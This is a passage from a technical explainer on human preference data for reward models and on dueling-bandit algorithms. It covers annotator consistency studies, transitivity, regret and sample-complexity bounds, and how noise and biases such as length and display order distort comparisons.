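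Evidence that individuals hold cyclic preferences is therefore weak, even for gambles that psychologists designed to produce cycles. A reward model may still be unable to represent people's choices. The professor's preferences are transitive at every moment, but no single set of scores for the three places matches her majority choices. A model could predict her choices if its input included where she had been teaching, but a developer may have no record of the circumstances that made an annotator favour one answer over another.

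### Preference matrices from search, sushi and moral dilemmas

Research on dueling bandits has its own measured matrices for groups of people. *Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) reports one from experiments with six ranking functions on the search engine of arXiv, an archive of scientific papers. The gaps are small, at most 0.11, and the majorities contain no cycle. But the matrix violates strong transitivity, because function A has a gap of 0.05 over B and B has a gap of 0.06 over D, while A's gap over D is only 0.04.

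That shortfall of 0.02 could be sampling error. Researchers would need about 4,800 comparisons of each pair to distinguish a gap of 0.04 from one of 0.06 with the usual 95% confidence. If the shortfall is real, it is mild, since this triple still satisfies relaxed transitivity with γ = 1.5.

Another common test case is a survey by Toshihiro Kamishima in which 5,000 people in Japan each ranked ten kinds of sushi. Researchers turn the rankings into a preference matrix by counting how many people placed one kind above another. In a matrix of 16 popular kinds that Komiyama and colleagues used in 2015, medium-fatty tuna was the Condorcet winner, which supports the assumption that a best option exists. The survey can't show whether individuals' preferences are transitive, because each person had to give a ranking.

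Moral questions divide people more sharply. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) fits a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. Each component of the mixture has its own scores and share of random answers. The choices in the largest component, which accounts for 59% of the comparisons, protect children and pregnant women. Those in the second, which accounts for 26%, protect doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. A third component accounts for the remaining 15%.

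A simplified example shows why one set of scores doesn't fit such answers. Suppose the first group would save a child first, then a doctor, then a criminal, while the second would save the doctor before the child and the criminal last. The other 15% of answers are coin tosses. People then save the child over the doctor 66.5% of the time, and save either of them over the criminal 92.5% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the child's odds against the criminal would have to be about twice the doctor's, but they are equal. Ranking the child first, the doctor second and the criminal third agrees with the majority on every pair, but doesn't show that the groups disagree about the child and the doctor.

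Chawla and colleagues report shares of comparisons, so their results don't show whether each person sticks to one principle or switches between principles from one dilemma to the next. They also caution that nobody has independently validated the components, and that correlated errors could look like several orderings.

### Do annotators agree with one another?

A figure like the 73% agreement in OpenAI's summarising project requires several people to judge the same pair, which much of the newer data doesn't allow. *The State of HUMAINE* describes a study by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research. Participants in the UK and the US talk to two anonymous models about a subject they choose, then compare the models on four aspects and pick an overall winner. The current run has 50,769 votes with a clear winner, from 23,707 people, but because each participant holds their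 own conversations, nobody else judges the same pair of conversations.

Prolific instead tested how well a program could predict the winner from the conversations. With features such as length, structure and flattery, plus quality scores from a language model, accuracy levelled off at about 66%. Having a language model judge both conversations directly changed accuracy by about one point, even when the model also had the rater's past explanations. Prolific also showed a language model the choices and had it explain them. The explanations were turned into new features, and the conversations were scored on these without revealing the winner. These features reduced accuracy by 1.4 points.

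The 66% prediction rate sets a lower limit on how consistent people's choices are. If people choose A over B with probability q, even a perfect predictor is right only as often as the larger of q and 1 − q. The result therefore implies that this larger probability averages at least 0.66, which is a gap of at least 0.16 from one half. If it were exactly 0.66 for every pair, two people judging the same pair independently would agree only 55% of the time. But people may be much more consistent than that, and the 34% of choices the program gets wrong may reflect qualities it doesn't measure. Prolific declines to call those choices noise because it has not yet asked people to judge the same conversations twice.

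Prolific suggests that the limit on accuracy is probably no coincidence, since a single factor explains 65% of the variance in participants' ratings. This is unconvincing because the two percentages measure different things and have different baselines, which are 50% accuracy for guessing and 0% of the variance for a factor that explains nothing.

The votes on separate aspects are more informative about rankings. In about 17% of decisive votes, the person preferred the losing model on at least one aspect, for instance because it seemed more trustworthy. People were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to repeat their pattern of deciding, even with different models and topics. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of how people judge. Trade-offs between aspects can break strong transitivity, as with Wu's cars, but they don't have to produce cycles.

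*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports a similar limit in a data set of 1.3 million preferences between long answers to questions. On a sample of about 5,000, GPT-4o picked the preferred answer 69% of the time, or 70% when its instructions defined nine quality criteria. A simple statistical model that combined scores on the nine criteria reached 68%.

At least 95% of these preferences are inferred from scores on forums such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, so they are not comparisons in the sense of dueling bandits. If a later comment has a higher score than an earlier one, the data set records that people prefer the later comment, although many voters may have read only one of them. Each comment has a single score, so preferences inferred in this way can't form a cycle and can't be used to test transitivity.

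### Do annotators agree with themselves?

A more basic check is whether people agree with their own earlier answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested this with two data sets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same annotators had rated identical or similar material more than once. They note that more widely used RLHF data sets rarely contain such repeats. People rated chatbots' answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests in PluriHarms, both on a scale from 0 to 100, so these data are only indirect evidence about comparisons.

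One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's offer of help, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues count two ratings as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points. How often this happens in PRISM is unclear, because they report 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in the main text but 55% of 43,933 pairs in an appendix, at the same similarity threshold.

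They then classified 44 inconsistent pairs in which the material was identical. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, or answers from people with no real opinion, and 32% to be preferences constructed on the spot. For example, an annotator rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These percentages apply only to the inconsistent pairs, not to all ratings.

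People without an opinion do limited harm to a scoring model if they choose at random, because equal scores represent a 50/50 choice exactly. Wording effects are more serious because they can push many answers in the same direction. One PluriHarms annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

Across three pairs of requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. In four other pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate one request as more harmful, and only 7.9% of answers reversed this order by more than 15 points. People may therefore be more consistent in judging which request is worse than in rating each one. But a single researcher decided the expected order, and seven pairs are too few to generalise from.

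Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five annotators and took each panel's majority verdict, with a rating of 50 as the dividing line. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. It is unclear how these counts lead to 18.6%. They also say that filtering moves the average rating by 13.2 points, but this is the difference between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much.

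Their measure of inconsistency compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. An annotator who carefully separates mild privacy requests from severe ones may therefore count as inconsistent, because their ratings vary within the theme. Less consistent annotators rated requests as less harmful on average (a correlation of −0.65), but this doesn't show that their judgments were worse. Most annotators' ratings varied less within themes than across random sets, which suggests that the ratings followed some pattern.

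Ghafouri and colleagues show convincingly that some annotators contradict themselves badly, and that developers should repeat some questions to find out how often this happens. Removing unreliable annotators in advance would be difficult, since demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. The study does not establish whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

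### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

Some evidence for comparisons comes from search engines. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, summarises a 2008 study by Radlinski and colleagues, who examined several absolute measures of how people used search results. None of the measures reliably predicted the quality of the ranking, while pairwise comparisons gave more consistent and accurate estimates. This supports using comparisons to interpret users' behaviour, but the study didn't test them against ratings that people give deliberately.

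The inconsistent ratings in PRISM suggest how comparisons might help annotators too. In the smaller sample, the same person's ratings of nearly identical material differed by 23.7 points on average. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, each rating has a standard deviation of about 21 points. An annotator who rated two answers on separate occasions would then put them in the wrong order about 25% of the time if their true ratings were 20 points apart. An annotator who sees both answers together is in the same mood and applies the same standard to both, so part of that error cancels out. Comparing them does not remove errors that favour one side of the pair, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first.

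Ratings and comparisons can also disagree for reasons other than noise. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic from 1971 in which people chose A over B directly but gave B the higher number. If the way people are asked changes which option they favour, neither method is just a more precise measure of one fixed preference. To find out which is more reliable, researchers would have to ask the same annotators for both kinds of answer on two occasions and count how often each method's ordering changed between them.

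### Cycles in AI judges

These results concern language models acting as judges, so they don't measure how often people produce cycles. In triples of long answers, Jahan and colleagues found cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's judgments, 12.2% of Llama 4's and 15.3% of Gemini 2.5's. They left out triples in which one answer had already won both its comparisons, so choosing at random would produce cycles in at least 33% of the remaining triples, compared with 25% of all triples. Chawla and colleagues tested strong transitivity directly in seven language models. In nearly all cases, the violations were larger than noise around a single set of scores would produce, and the models' choices remained intransitive when the wording of the question and the order of the options stayed the same.

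## How many comparisons does it take to find the best option?

Suppose a learner compares A with B n times, and A has a gap of g over B. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the share of comparisons that A wins misses q(A,B) by g or more with probability at most 2e^(−2ng²). If it misses by less than g, the share is above one half and the learner correctly picks A. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for n gives

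n = ln(40) / (2g²) ≈ 1.84 / g²

| Gap | Comparisons for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 185 |
| 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons needed, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of that number. The constant is conservative because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible q. For example, at a gap of 0.2, a majority vote over just 17 comparisons is right 96% of the time.

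The formula also assumes that the learner knows the gap and can fix n in advance. A learner that doesn't know the gap must keep comparing until the confidence interval around its observed win rate excludes 0.5. After 47 comparisons at a gap of 0.2, the margin of error is still about 0.2, so the interval excludes 0.5 only about half the time. The interval reliably excludes 0.5 only when the margin is half the gap, which takes four times as many comparisons.

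With many options, the number of pairs matters too. If every gap among 100 options is at least 0.1, a learner needs about 3 million comparisons to be 95% sure of the winner in all 4,950 pairs. If it started with a correct guess at the best option, it could confirm the guess with about 41,000 comparisons, using only the 99 pairs that include that option. Much of the theory is about getting close to the smaller figure without knowing the best option in advance.

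### Interleaved Filter

Yue and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Interleaved Filter, which keeps one option as a candidate and tests it against all the others:

1. Pick a candidate at random.
2. Compare it once with each remaining option, then go round again, keeping a tally and a margin of error for each opponent.
3. Drop any opponent that the candidate clearly beats, meaning that the whole interval is on the candidate's side of one half.
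4. If an opponent clearly beats the candidate, drop the candidate and make that opponent the new one. Also drop every option that was behind the old candidate in the tally, even if the result was not yet clear. Start new tallies.
5. When only the candidate remains, show it against itself for the rest of the T rounds.

A wrong choice in the last step could add regret in every remaining round, so the learner keeps the probability of a wrong choice below 1/T, where T is the total number of rounds. This keeps the expected regret from a mistake below a constant, but it requires much more than 95% certainty. With 100 options, a million rounds and a gap of 0.1, the algorithm needs about 9,200 comparisons to shrink its margin of error to 0.05, half the gap. The number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of T, because the probability of error falls exponentially as comparisons are added.

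Yue and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most a constant times K log T / g, where g is now the gap between the best option and the second best. The constant doesn't depend on K, T or g.

The proof needs strong transitivity to show that the candidates improve quickly. Under this assumption, the better of two options is at least as likely to beat the current candidate. So in the worst case, all the options better than the candidate are equally likely to replace it. Even then, a learner starting from the worst of 100 options would go through only about six candidates on average. Strong transitivity also justifies dropping options early in step 4. If one of them were better than the new candidate, it should have beaten the old candidate at least as often as the new one did, but it was behind the old candidate.

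The triangle inequality limits the regret from showing two poor options together. Suppose the best option is A, the candidate is B, and the opponent is C. If C is much worse than A, then by the inequality either B is much worse than A, and A will soon replace it, or C is much worse than B, and the learner will soon drop C. A pair with a large regret per comparison therefore doesn't stay in use for long. A match takes about log T divided by the square of a gap, measured in comparisons, and each comparison adds regret of at most about three times that gap, so the match's total regret is about log T divided by the gap. The proof for weak regret doesn't need the triangle inequality, because weak regret counts only the better of the two options.

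### Beat the Mean

Interleaved Filter can do badly when strong transitivity fails. In *Beat the Mean Bandit*, Yue and Joachims (2011) simulated preferences in which most options beat the one directly below them by a larger gap than they beat options further down. The option most likely to replace a candidate was the one just above it, so the algorithm could climb through nearly the whole ranking one place at a time. When the gaps between neighbours were 1.3 times as large as the others, the algorithm's regret grew faster than linearly with the number of options.

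The Beat the Mean algorithm repeatedly compares the option that has the fewest recorded comparisons with a randomly chosen remaining option, instead of testing one candidate against all the others. Each option's win rate estimates its average probability of beating the remaining options. When the lowest win rate is clearly below the highest, the algorithm drops the lowest option, deletes all comparisons that involved it, and continues.

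The best option, meaning the one that beats each of the others more often than not, may not have the highest average probability of winning. Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Dueling Bandits*, give an example in which A beats B with probability 0.55 and C with probability 0.8, while B beats C with probability 0.95. Counting a comparison with itself as one half, A averages 0.617 and B averages 0.633. An algorithm that drops every option whose average is clearly below the highest would therefore eventually discard A. If it instead drops only the option with the lowest average, it removes C, and A then wins against B.

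The triangle inequality ensures that the best option's average exceeds the worst option's by at least the gap between the two. Relaxed transitivity limits any other option's lead over the worst to at most 2γ² times that gap. Yue and Joachims widen the margin of error by a factor of 3γ² so that such a lead doesn't cause the learner to drop the best option.

With high probability, the regret is provably at most of order γ⁷K log T / g, where g is the best option's smallest gap over any other. The seventh power comes from three factors. A margin that is γ² times wider takes γ⁴ times as many comparisons to shrink to the same width. Comparisons left over from earlier rounds can add another factor of γ², because a worse option the learner has already dropped may have been closer to the best by a factor of γ. Finally, the regret of each comparison can be γ times the worst remaining option's gap.

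At γ = 2 this multiplies the bound by 128, and at γ = 1.5, the value Yue and Joachims report for their search data, by 17. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, found much higher values of 4.85, 11.6 and 47.3 in sets of 16, 32 and 64 search-ranking functions. The smallest of these multiplies the bound by about 63,000. Yue and Joachims think the bound is loose, and the algorithm may need far fewer comparisons in practice. But the algorithm also requires the user to supply γ. If the user's value is too low, the algorithm may choose an option with a high average instead of the one that beats every other option.

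### Relative UCB

Zoghi and colleagues assume only that there is a Condorcet winner. Their algorithm, Relative UCB, gets its name from the upper confidence bound, the highest value of a probability that the data still make plausible. For each pair, it computes

u(A,B) = (share of comparisons A has won against B) + √(α ln t / n)

where t is the round, n is the number of times the learner has compared the pair, and α is a constant above one half. For a pair that it has never compared, it sets the value well above one half.

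In each round, the learner picks an option that could still be the Condorcet winner, meaning that its upper bound is at least one half against every other option. It then chooses as the opponent the option with the highest upper bound against the first, where any option's upper bound against itself is fixed at one half. It therefore compares an option with itself only when no other option has a plausible chance of beating it. The learner never permanently drops an option, and it doesn't need to know T.

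The proof uses the Condorcet winner to show that the learner soon stops comparing two inferior options. Suppose A is the best option, and the learner picks B and then chooses C as its opponent. The data must still allow B to beat C, or the learner wouldn't have picked B. They must also allow C to beat B at least as often as A does, or the learner would have chosen A as the opponent. The interval for B against C is therefore at least as wide as the gap of A over B. Each comparison narrows the interval, so this can happen only a limited number of times. The argument assumes nothing about q(B,C), so it holds even if the options below A form cycles.

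The limit applies to each pair separately, so the regret bound in the 2013 paper sums over all pairs and grows with K² log T. With 100 options, gaps of 0.1 and α = 1, the bound after a million rounds is 27 million comparisons, which is more than the learner has made. Sui and colleagues report a better bound from later work, of order K² + K log T. The K² term doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The K log T term does, but it comes from only about K pairs, because the learner eventually settles on the best option as the one it tests against the others. Sui and colleagues also describe MergeRUCB, which removes the K² term by splitting the options into small batches and comparing them only within each batch.

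In simulations with up to 64 ranking functions, Relative UCB had a fifth to a tenth of the regret of an earlier algorithm that also assumes only a Condorcet winner, and its advantage over Beat the Mean was larger. Using the same data, Zoghi and colleagues found that over 97% of subsets of the ranking functions had a Condorcet winner at every subset size, while the share with a total order fell rapidly as the subsets grew. These results are only indirect evidence about people because the clicks came from a model of user behaviour.

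### The lowest possible regret

Yue and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than K log T / g for every preference matrix, even with strong transitivity and the triangle inequality. Suppose A is the best of K options, C is one of the others, and the better option in every pair has a gap of g. To reject C, a learner has to rule out the possibility that C is the best and everything else is the same. Only comparisons that include C help, and each gives information proportional to g². A learner with low regret has to be wrong very rarely, which takes about log T units of information. It therefore needs about log T / g² comparisons involving C, each with a regret of order g, so C adds regret of order log T / g, as does every other inferior option.

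This lower bound uses a matrix in which all gaps are equal. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, derive one for each individual matrix with a Condorcet winner. To rule out an option, the learner has to show that it loses to something, but not necessarily to the best option. For each inferior option i, the unavoidable regret is about log T times the smallest value, over all options j that beat i, of

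(average regret of comparing i with j) / d(q(i,j), ½)

where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how quickly repeated comparisons reveal that q(i,j) is not one half. Adding up these minimum values gives the lower bound.

Suppose A beats B with a gap of 0.1, B beats C with a gap of 0.3, and A beats C with a gap of only 0.05. Comparing C with A adds a regret of only 0.025 per comparison, but each comparison gives so little information that ruling out C this way takes a total regret of about 5 log T. Comparing C with B adds three times as much regret per comparison, but rules out C with a total regret of only about 0.39 log T.

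Komiyama and colleagues' algorithm, Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence (RMED), applies this reasoning to its tallies. For each option, it adds up the evidence that the option isn't the Condorcet winner. For every opponent that has beaten the option in more than half of their comparisons, it adds the number of those comparisons times the divergence of the observed win rate from one half. The learner keeps testing an option until the evidence against it exceeds about log t. One version, RMED2, also estimates which opponent would rule out each option with the least regret. RMED2's regret matches the lower bound, including the constant, as T grows.

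### Finding a good option with the fewest comparisons

An algorithm with low sample complexity can have high regret. Yue and colleagues discuss a tournament that needs only about K/g² comparisons at a fixed confidence, where g is the smallest gap between any two options. If several poor options are almost equally bad, the tournament may make a very large number of high-regret comparisons to determine which is better.

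A paid annotation project can avoid such wasted effort by accepting a near-best option, one that does not lose to any other by a gap larger than a tolerance ε. Knockout, one of two algorithms that Moein Falahatgar and colleagues developed for this in 2017, pairs the options at random, keeps the winner of each pair, and repeats until one remains. Because the number of pairs halves each round, the learner can make more comparisons per pair in later rounds and still keep the total on the order of K/ε² at a fixed confidence.

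Knockout may discard the best option when it meets one almost as good. That option may then lose to another slightly worse one, and so on. By the triangle inequality, the best option's gap over the final winner is at most the sum of these small gaps, and the algorithm sets the tolerances for each round so that they total at most ε. If a winner instead loses to a better option, strong transitivity ensures that the best option's gap over the new winner is no larger than before.

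Sequential elimination doesn't need the triangle inequality. It compares the current option with each of the others in turn and replaces it only when the other option is clearly better. Suppose the learner rejects D because D isn't better than the current option B by more than ε, and later replaces B with C because C is better. If D beat C by more than ε, strong transitivity would require D to beat B by at least as much, contradicting the earlier result. The losses therefore don't accumulate as the current option changes. The method takes on the order of K log K / ε² comparisons, since the learner has to be right in nearly all of K decisions, and a refined version removes the log K factor.

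### When a full ranking costs much more

Without noise, merge sort can rank 100 options with at most 573 comparisons, because it infers the results of most pairs from other comparisons. If A beats B and B beats C, it doesn't need to compare A with C. Falahatgar and colleagues showed that when answers are noisy but the preferences satisfy strong transitivity and the triangle inequality, a nearly correct ranking of K options takes on the order of K log K / ε² comparisons. A nearly correct ranking never puts an option above one that beats it by more than ε. The group's 2017 algorithm needed an extra factor of (log log K)³, which they removed in 2018.

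Without the triangle inequality, the number of comparisons needed grows with K², even if strong transitivity holds. Suppose every comparison among 100 options is almost a fair coin toss, except that the top option always beats the bottom one. This satisfies strong transitivity, which puts no upper limit on the gap between them. A nearly correct ranking only has to put the top option above the bottom one, but the learner has to find that pair among 4,950.

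The task is like finding one biased coin among 4,949 fair ones, where tossing the fair coins gives no information about where the biased one is. If the learner never compares the special pair, it has a 50% chance of ordering those two options correctly. To be right 95% of the time, it must have at least a 90% chance of comparing that pair, which requires comparing at least 4,455 different pairs. In practice it needs more comparisons than that, because a single answer from the special pair looks like any other.

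The triangle inequality rules this situation out. If the top option has a gap of 0.5 over the bottom one, each of the other 98 options must have a gap of at least 0.25 with one of those two. Large gaps therefore appear in many pairs, so the learner can find one without checking every pair.

Finding a near-best option is easy in the coin example because every option except the bottom one qualifies, so a random choice is right 99% of the time. But it can also take order K² comparisons if the learner can assume only a total order, as Falahatgar and colleagues showed in 2018. Suppose each option loses clearly to the one just above it, and all other pairs are almost even. Only the top option has no clear loss, so to find it the learner has to search for every other option's single clear loss.

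### Using the whole preference matrix

A learner can identify a Condorcet winner by showing either that one option beats all the others or that each of the others loses to at least one option. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) works out when the second approach takes fewer comparisons.

Showing directly that an option beats all the others takes a number of comparisons equal to log(1/δ) times the sum of 1/gap² over its opponents, where δ is the permitted chance of error. Alternatively, the learner can rule out each inferior option by finding an opponent that clearly beats it and comparing the two often enough to be sure. If s of the K options beat an inferior option by a gap of at least Δ, finding one of them takes about K/(sΔ²) comparisons, and confirming the loss takes about log(1/δ)/Δ². Ensuring with high confidence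 that the search succeeds for every inferior option adds a smaller term.

Suppose there are 100 options, δ = 0.05, and the best option has a gap of only 0.05 over each of the others. Ignoring constants and further logarithms, the direct method takes about 119,000 comparisons. If each inferior option loses to ten others by 0.3, the alternative takes about 15,000. If each loses to only one other by 0.3, it takes about 117,000, because almost all the comparisons go into finding that opponent, which is again a search for a hidden coin. Saad and colleagues prove that this search is unavoidable, in the sense that the entries of any matrix without ties can be rearranged so that every reliable algorithm needs the number of comparisons calculated this way, up to logarithmic factors.

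Under strong transitivity, the best option is also the strongest opponent of every other option. Comparing two inferior options is therefore never more informative than comparing one of them with the best, so it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed.

Their algorithm can be run without knowing in advance which way takes fewer comparisons. In each round, it looks for a strong opponent for every remaining option, combines the result with a measure of how the option does in its weaker matchups with other remaining options, and drops the lowest-scoring eighth. If it can't confirm the final answer, it doubles the comparison budget and starts again. In simulations with 100 to 900 options, the number of comparisons grew more slowly than for two earlier methods. But Saad and colleagues adjusted each method's constants because those in the proofs are too conservative. The bound also omits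 several logarithmic factors, including one raised to the sixth power. The results are therefore better evidence of how the number of comparisons grows than of how many a particular project would need.

### The cost of repeatable runs

All these algorithms use earlier answers to choose the next pair. If a developer ran one twice with different annotators, a few early disagreements could lead to very different pairs, and so different training data for a reward model. Deb and colleagues ask for an algorithm that, when run twice with the same random seed but independent answers, chooses the same sequence of pairs both times with probability at least 1 − ρ.

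Their algorithms, based on Beat the Mean, round each estimated average to a grid whose position is random but the same in both runs, so small differences between the estimates rarely change a decision. Under strong transitivity and the triangle inequality, the regret is at most on the order of K²H/ρ², ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the sum of 1/gap over the options that the best one beats. For 100 options and ρ = 0.1, K²/ρ² is a million. Under relaxed transitivity, the bound becomes γ⁸K⁴H/ρ². Deb and colleagues leave open whether the larger power of K is necessary. A developer who fixes all the pairs in advance needs no extra comparisons to get the same pairs every time, but can't use early answers to avoid uninformative ones.

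### Costs by assumption and goal

In the table, g is the smallest gap between the best option and any other, and ε is the error allowed in a near-best option or a nearly correct ranking. The entries leave out constant factors, and the last three rows also leave out some logarithms. The rows for sample complexity assume a fixed confidence level.

| Assumption | Goal | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
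| Strong transitivity and triangle inequality | Low regret | Interleaved Filter | K log T / g |
| Relaxed transitivity and triangle inequality | Low regret | Beat the Mean | γ⁷K log T / g |
| Condorcet winner | Low regret | Relative UCB | K² + K log T, with factors that depend on the gaps |
| Condorcet winner | Low regret | RMED2 | The lowest possible multiple of log T for each matrix |
| Strong transitivity and triangle inequality | Near-best option | Knockout | K/ε² |
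| Strong transitivity | Near-best option | Sequential elimination | K log K / ε² |
| Total order | Near-best option | Any | At least K² |
| Strong transitivity and triangle inequality | Nearly correct ranking | Noisy sorting | K log K / ε² |
| Strong transitivity | Nearly correct ranking | Any | At least K² |
| Condorcet winner | Exact best option | Saad and colleagues' algorithm | The cheaper of confirming the winner's wins and finding a loss for every other option |
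| Strong transitivity and triangle inequality | Low regret with repeatable runs | Deb and colleagues' algorithm | K²H/ρ² |
| Relaxed transitivity and triangle inequality | Low regret with repeatable runs | Deb and colleagues' algorithm | γ⁸K⁴H/ρ² |

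## What do errors and one-sided comparisons cost?

The results in the previous section assume that each judgment is an unbiased sample from the preference matrix being learned. But annotators misread questions, click the wrong button, and favour answers for reasons unrelated to quality. Some of these errors only increase the number of comparisons needed, but others produce a wrong ranking no matter how many comparisons the learner makes.

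### Random flips

Suppose people give the opposite of their intended answer in a share e of comparisons, whichever options they see. The recorded probability that A beats B is then

(1 − e) × q(A,B) + e × (1 − q(A,B))

If each comparison is flipped with probability e, the gap between the win probability and one half is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so flips multiply that number by 1/(1 − 2e)².

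| Flip rate | Recorded probability when q(A,B) is 0.7 | Comparisons needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.66 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.62 | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 0.54 | 25 times |
| 50% | 0.50 | No number is enough |

When the flip rate is below 50%, every gap keeps its sign, so the majority order and any Condorcet winner stay the same. Strong transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality also still hold, because they only compare gaps and all the gaps shrink by the same factor. The previous section's algorithms therefore still work, but more slowly. In *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gaillard (2022) flipped 20% and then 40% of the answers in simulations with ten options. All five algorithms they tested, including Relative UCB and RMED, did much worse as the flip rate rose.

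If people make errors more often on some pairs than on others, the gaps shrink by different factors. The majority order stays the same as long as every flip rate is below 50%, but strong transitivity may no longer hold.

### Noise sets the scale of the scores

Flips do change Bradley–Terry scores. In the three-summary example, a 20% flip rate lowers the probabilities of 0.7 to 0.62 and the probability of 0.845 to 0.707. The score gap between neighbours falls from 0.85 to 0.49, and the gap between A and C falls from 1.69 to 0.88. The larger gap shrinks proportionally more, so the recorded probabilities no longer fit the model exactly, and the product of the odds rises from 1 to 1.10. At this flip rate, an option wins at most 80% of its recorded comparisons against any other, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39.

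This happens because Bradley–Terry scores have no unit of their own. Suppose a person's impression of each option is its score plus some random noise, and the person picks the option with the better impression. Doubling both the scores and the noise changes none of the choices, so comparisons can determine only the ratio of the scores to the noise. The model sets the scale by assuming noise of a standard size. If two groups of annotators have the same tastes but one group's impressions are twice as noisy, that group's fitted scores will be half as far apart.

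In RLHF, halving all the scores has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A language model trained on careless annotators' answers will therefore change less than one trained on careful annotators', even if both groups rank everything in the same order.

Without noise, the scale is undefined. If A beats B in 20 comparisons out of 20, the likelihood is 0.87 at a score gap of 5 and 0.999 at a gap of 10, and it keeps rising, so no finite gap fits best. The data rule out small gaps, since 20 straight wins would have a probability below 5% if the gap were less than 1.8, but they set no upper limit. If A had lost one of the 20 comparisons, the best-fitting gap would be 2.94. The same problem arises in a larger data set if the options can be split into two groups so that one group won every comparison with the other. A developer can keep the scores finite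 by penalising large ones or stopping the fitting early, but then the penalty or the stopping point determines the scale.

A developer who knows the flip rate e can include it in the model by setting the recorded probability to e + (1 − 2e) × σ(score gap), where σ is the logistic curve. This undoes the compression and makes the fit less sensitive to single upsets. When the score gap is 6, an upset pushes the two scores together with a gradient of 0.998 in the ordinary model, but only 0.007 in a model that allows for 20% flips, because a flip is a much more likely explanation for the upset.

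The flip rate is hard to learn from the comparisons alone. A recorded probability of 0.62 could come from a true 0.7 with 20% flips or a true 0.62 with none. The odds test could in principle distinguish these cases, but it would take over 5,000 comparisons of each pair to detect that a product is 1.10 instead of 1. It is easier to include some pairs with an undisputed right answer and count how often people get them wrong.

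### Biases that more data cannot remove

Suppose 60% of people would prefer A to B on content alone, so A's odds are 3 to 2. But B is longer, and its length doubles the odds that people choose it. A's odds fall to 3 to 4, and it wins only 43% of the time. The majority favours B with a probability of 93% after 101 comparisons and almost certainly after 1,001, so more data makes the learner more likely to pick the wrong answer.

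Checking whether the answers are consistent may not reveal this bias. If each extra word multiplies the odds by the same factor, the log-odds that A beats B are

(s(A) + b × length(A)) − (s(B) + b × length(B))

where b is the effect of one word. Each bracket is itself a Bradley–Terry score, so the answers pass the odds test perfectly. Adding length to the model as a separate variable doesn't help if every option also has its own free score, because the scores can absorb any change in b.

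To identify b, the developer has to vary length while holding content fixed, for example by showing people an answer next to a padded version of it. If the padded version wins two thirds of the time, the extra length doubles the odds of winning, and the developer can subtract that effect from the fitted scores. This assumes that padding affects people the same way extra length does in ordinary answers. The experiment also can't show whether a preference for length is an error, since readers may want the additional detail. To decide that, the developer needs a standard outside the comparisons, such as whether the answer is correct.

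Display order is easier to correct because the developer controls it. Suppose A would win 55% of comparisons without any order effect, and being shown first multiplies an option's odds of winning by 1.5. If the interface always shows B first, A wins 45% of the time and appears worse. If the interface shows each option first half the time, A wins 65% of the comparisons in which it comes first and 45% of the others, so it wins most comparisons overall. The average of the log-odds in the two orders is the true score gap, and half the difference between them is the size of the bias.

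### What lopsided comparisons reveal

Even error-free answers can be uninformative. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information one comparison gives about a score gap equals the slope of the logistic curve at that gap, which is q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the better option wins. Where the curve is nearly flat, very different score gaps produce almost the same probability, an effect called saturation. For instance, to tell a score gap of 4 from one of 6, a learner has to notice that the worse option wins 18 comparisons in a thousand instead of two or three.

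The table gives approximate numbers of comparisons for two tasks, both at 95% confidence. The last column uses the previous section's formula.

| Score gap | Probability that the better option wins | Slope | Comparisons to estimate the score gap to within 0.5 | Comparisons to name the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 61 | No number is enough |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.248 | 62 | 743 |
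| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 146 | 13 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 870 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 6,230 | 8 |

Near-ties are therefore the most informative pairs about the size of a score gap, but also the hardest to decide. Naming the better option requires only the sign of the gap. When the gap is 0.2, an error of 0.3 can reverse the sign, so the learner needs a very precise estimate. An error of 3 would not reverse it if the gap were 6.

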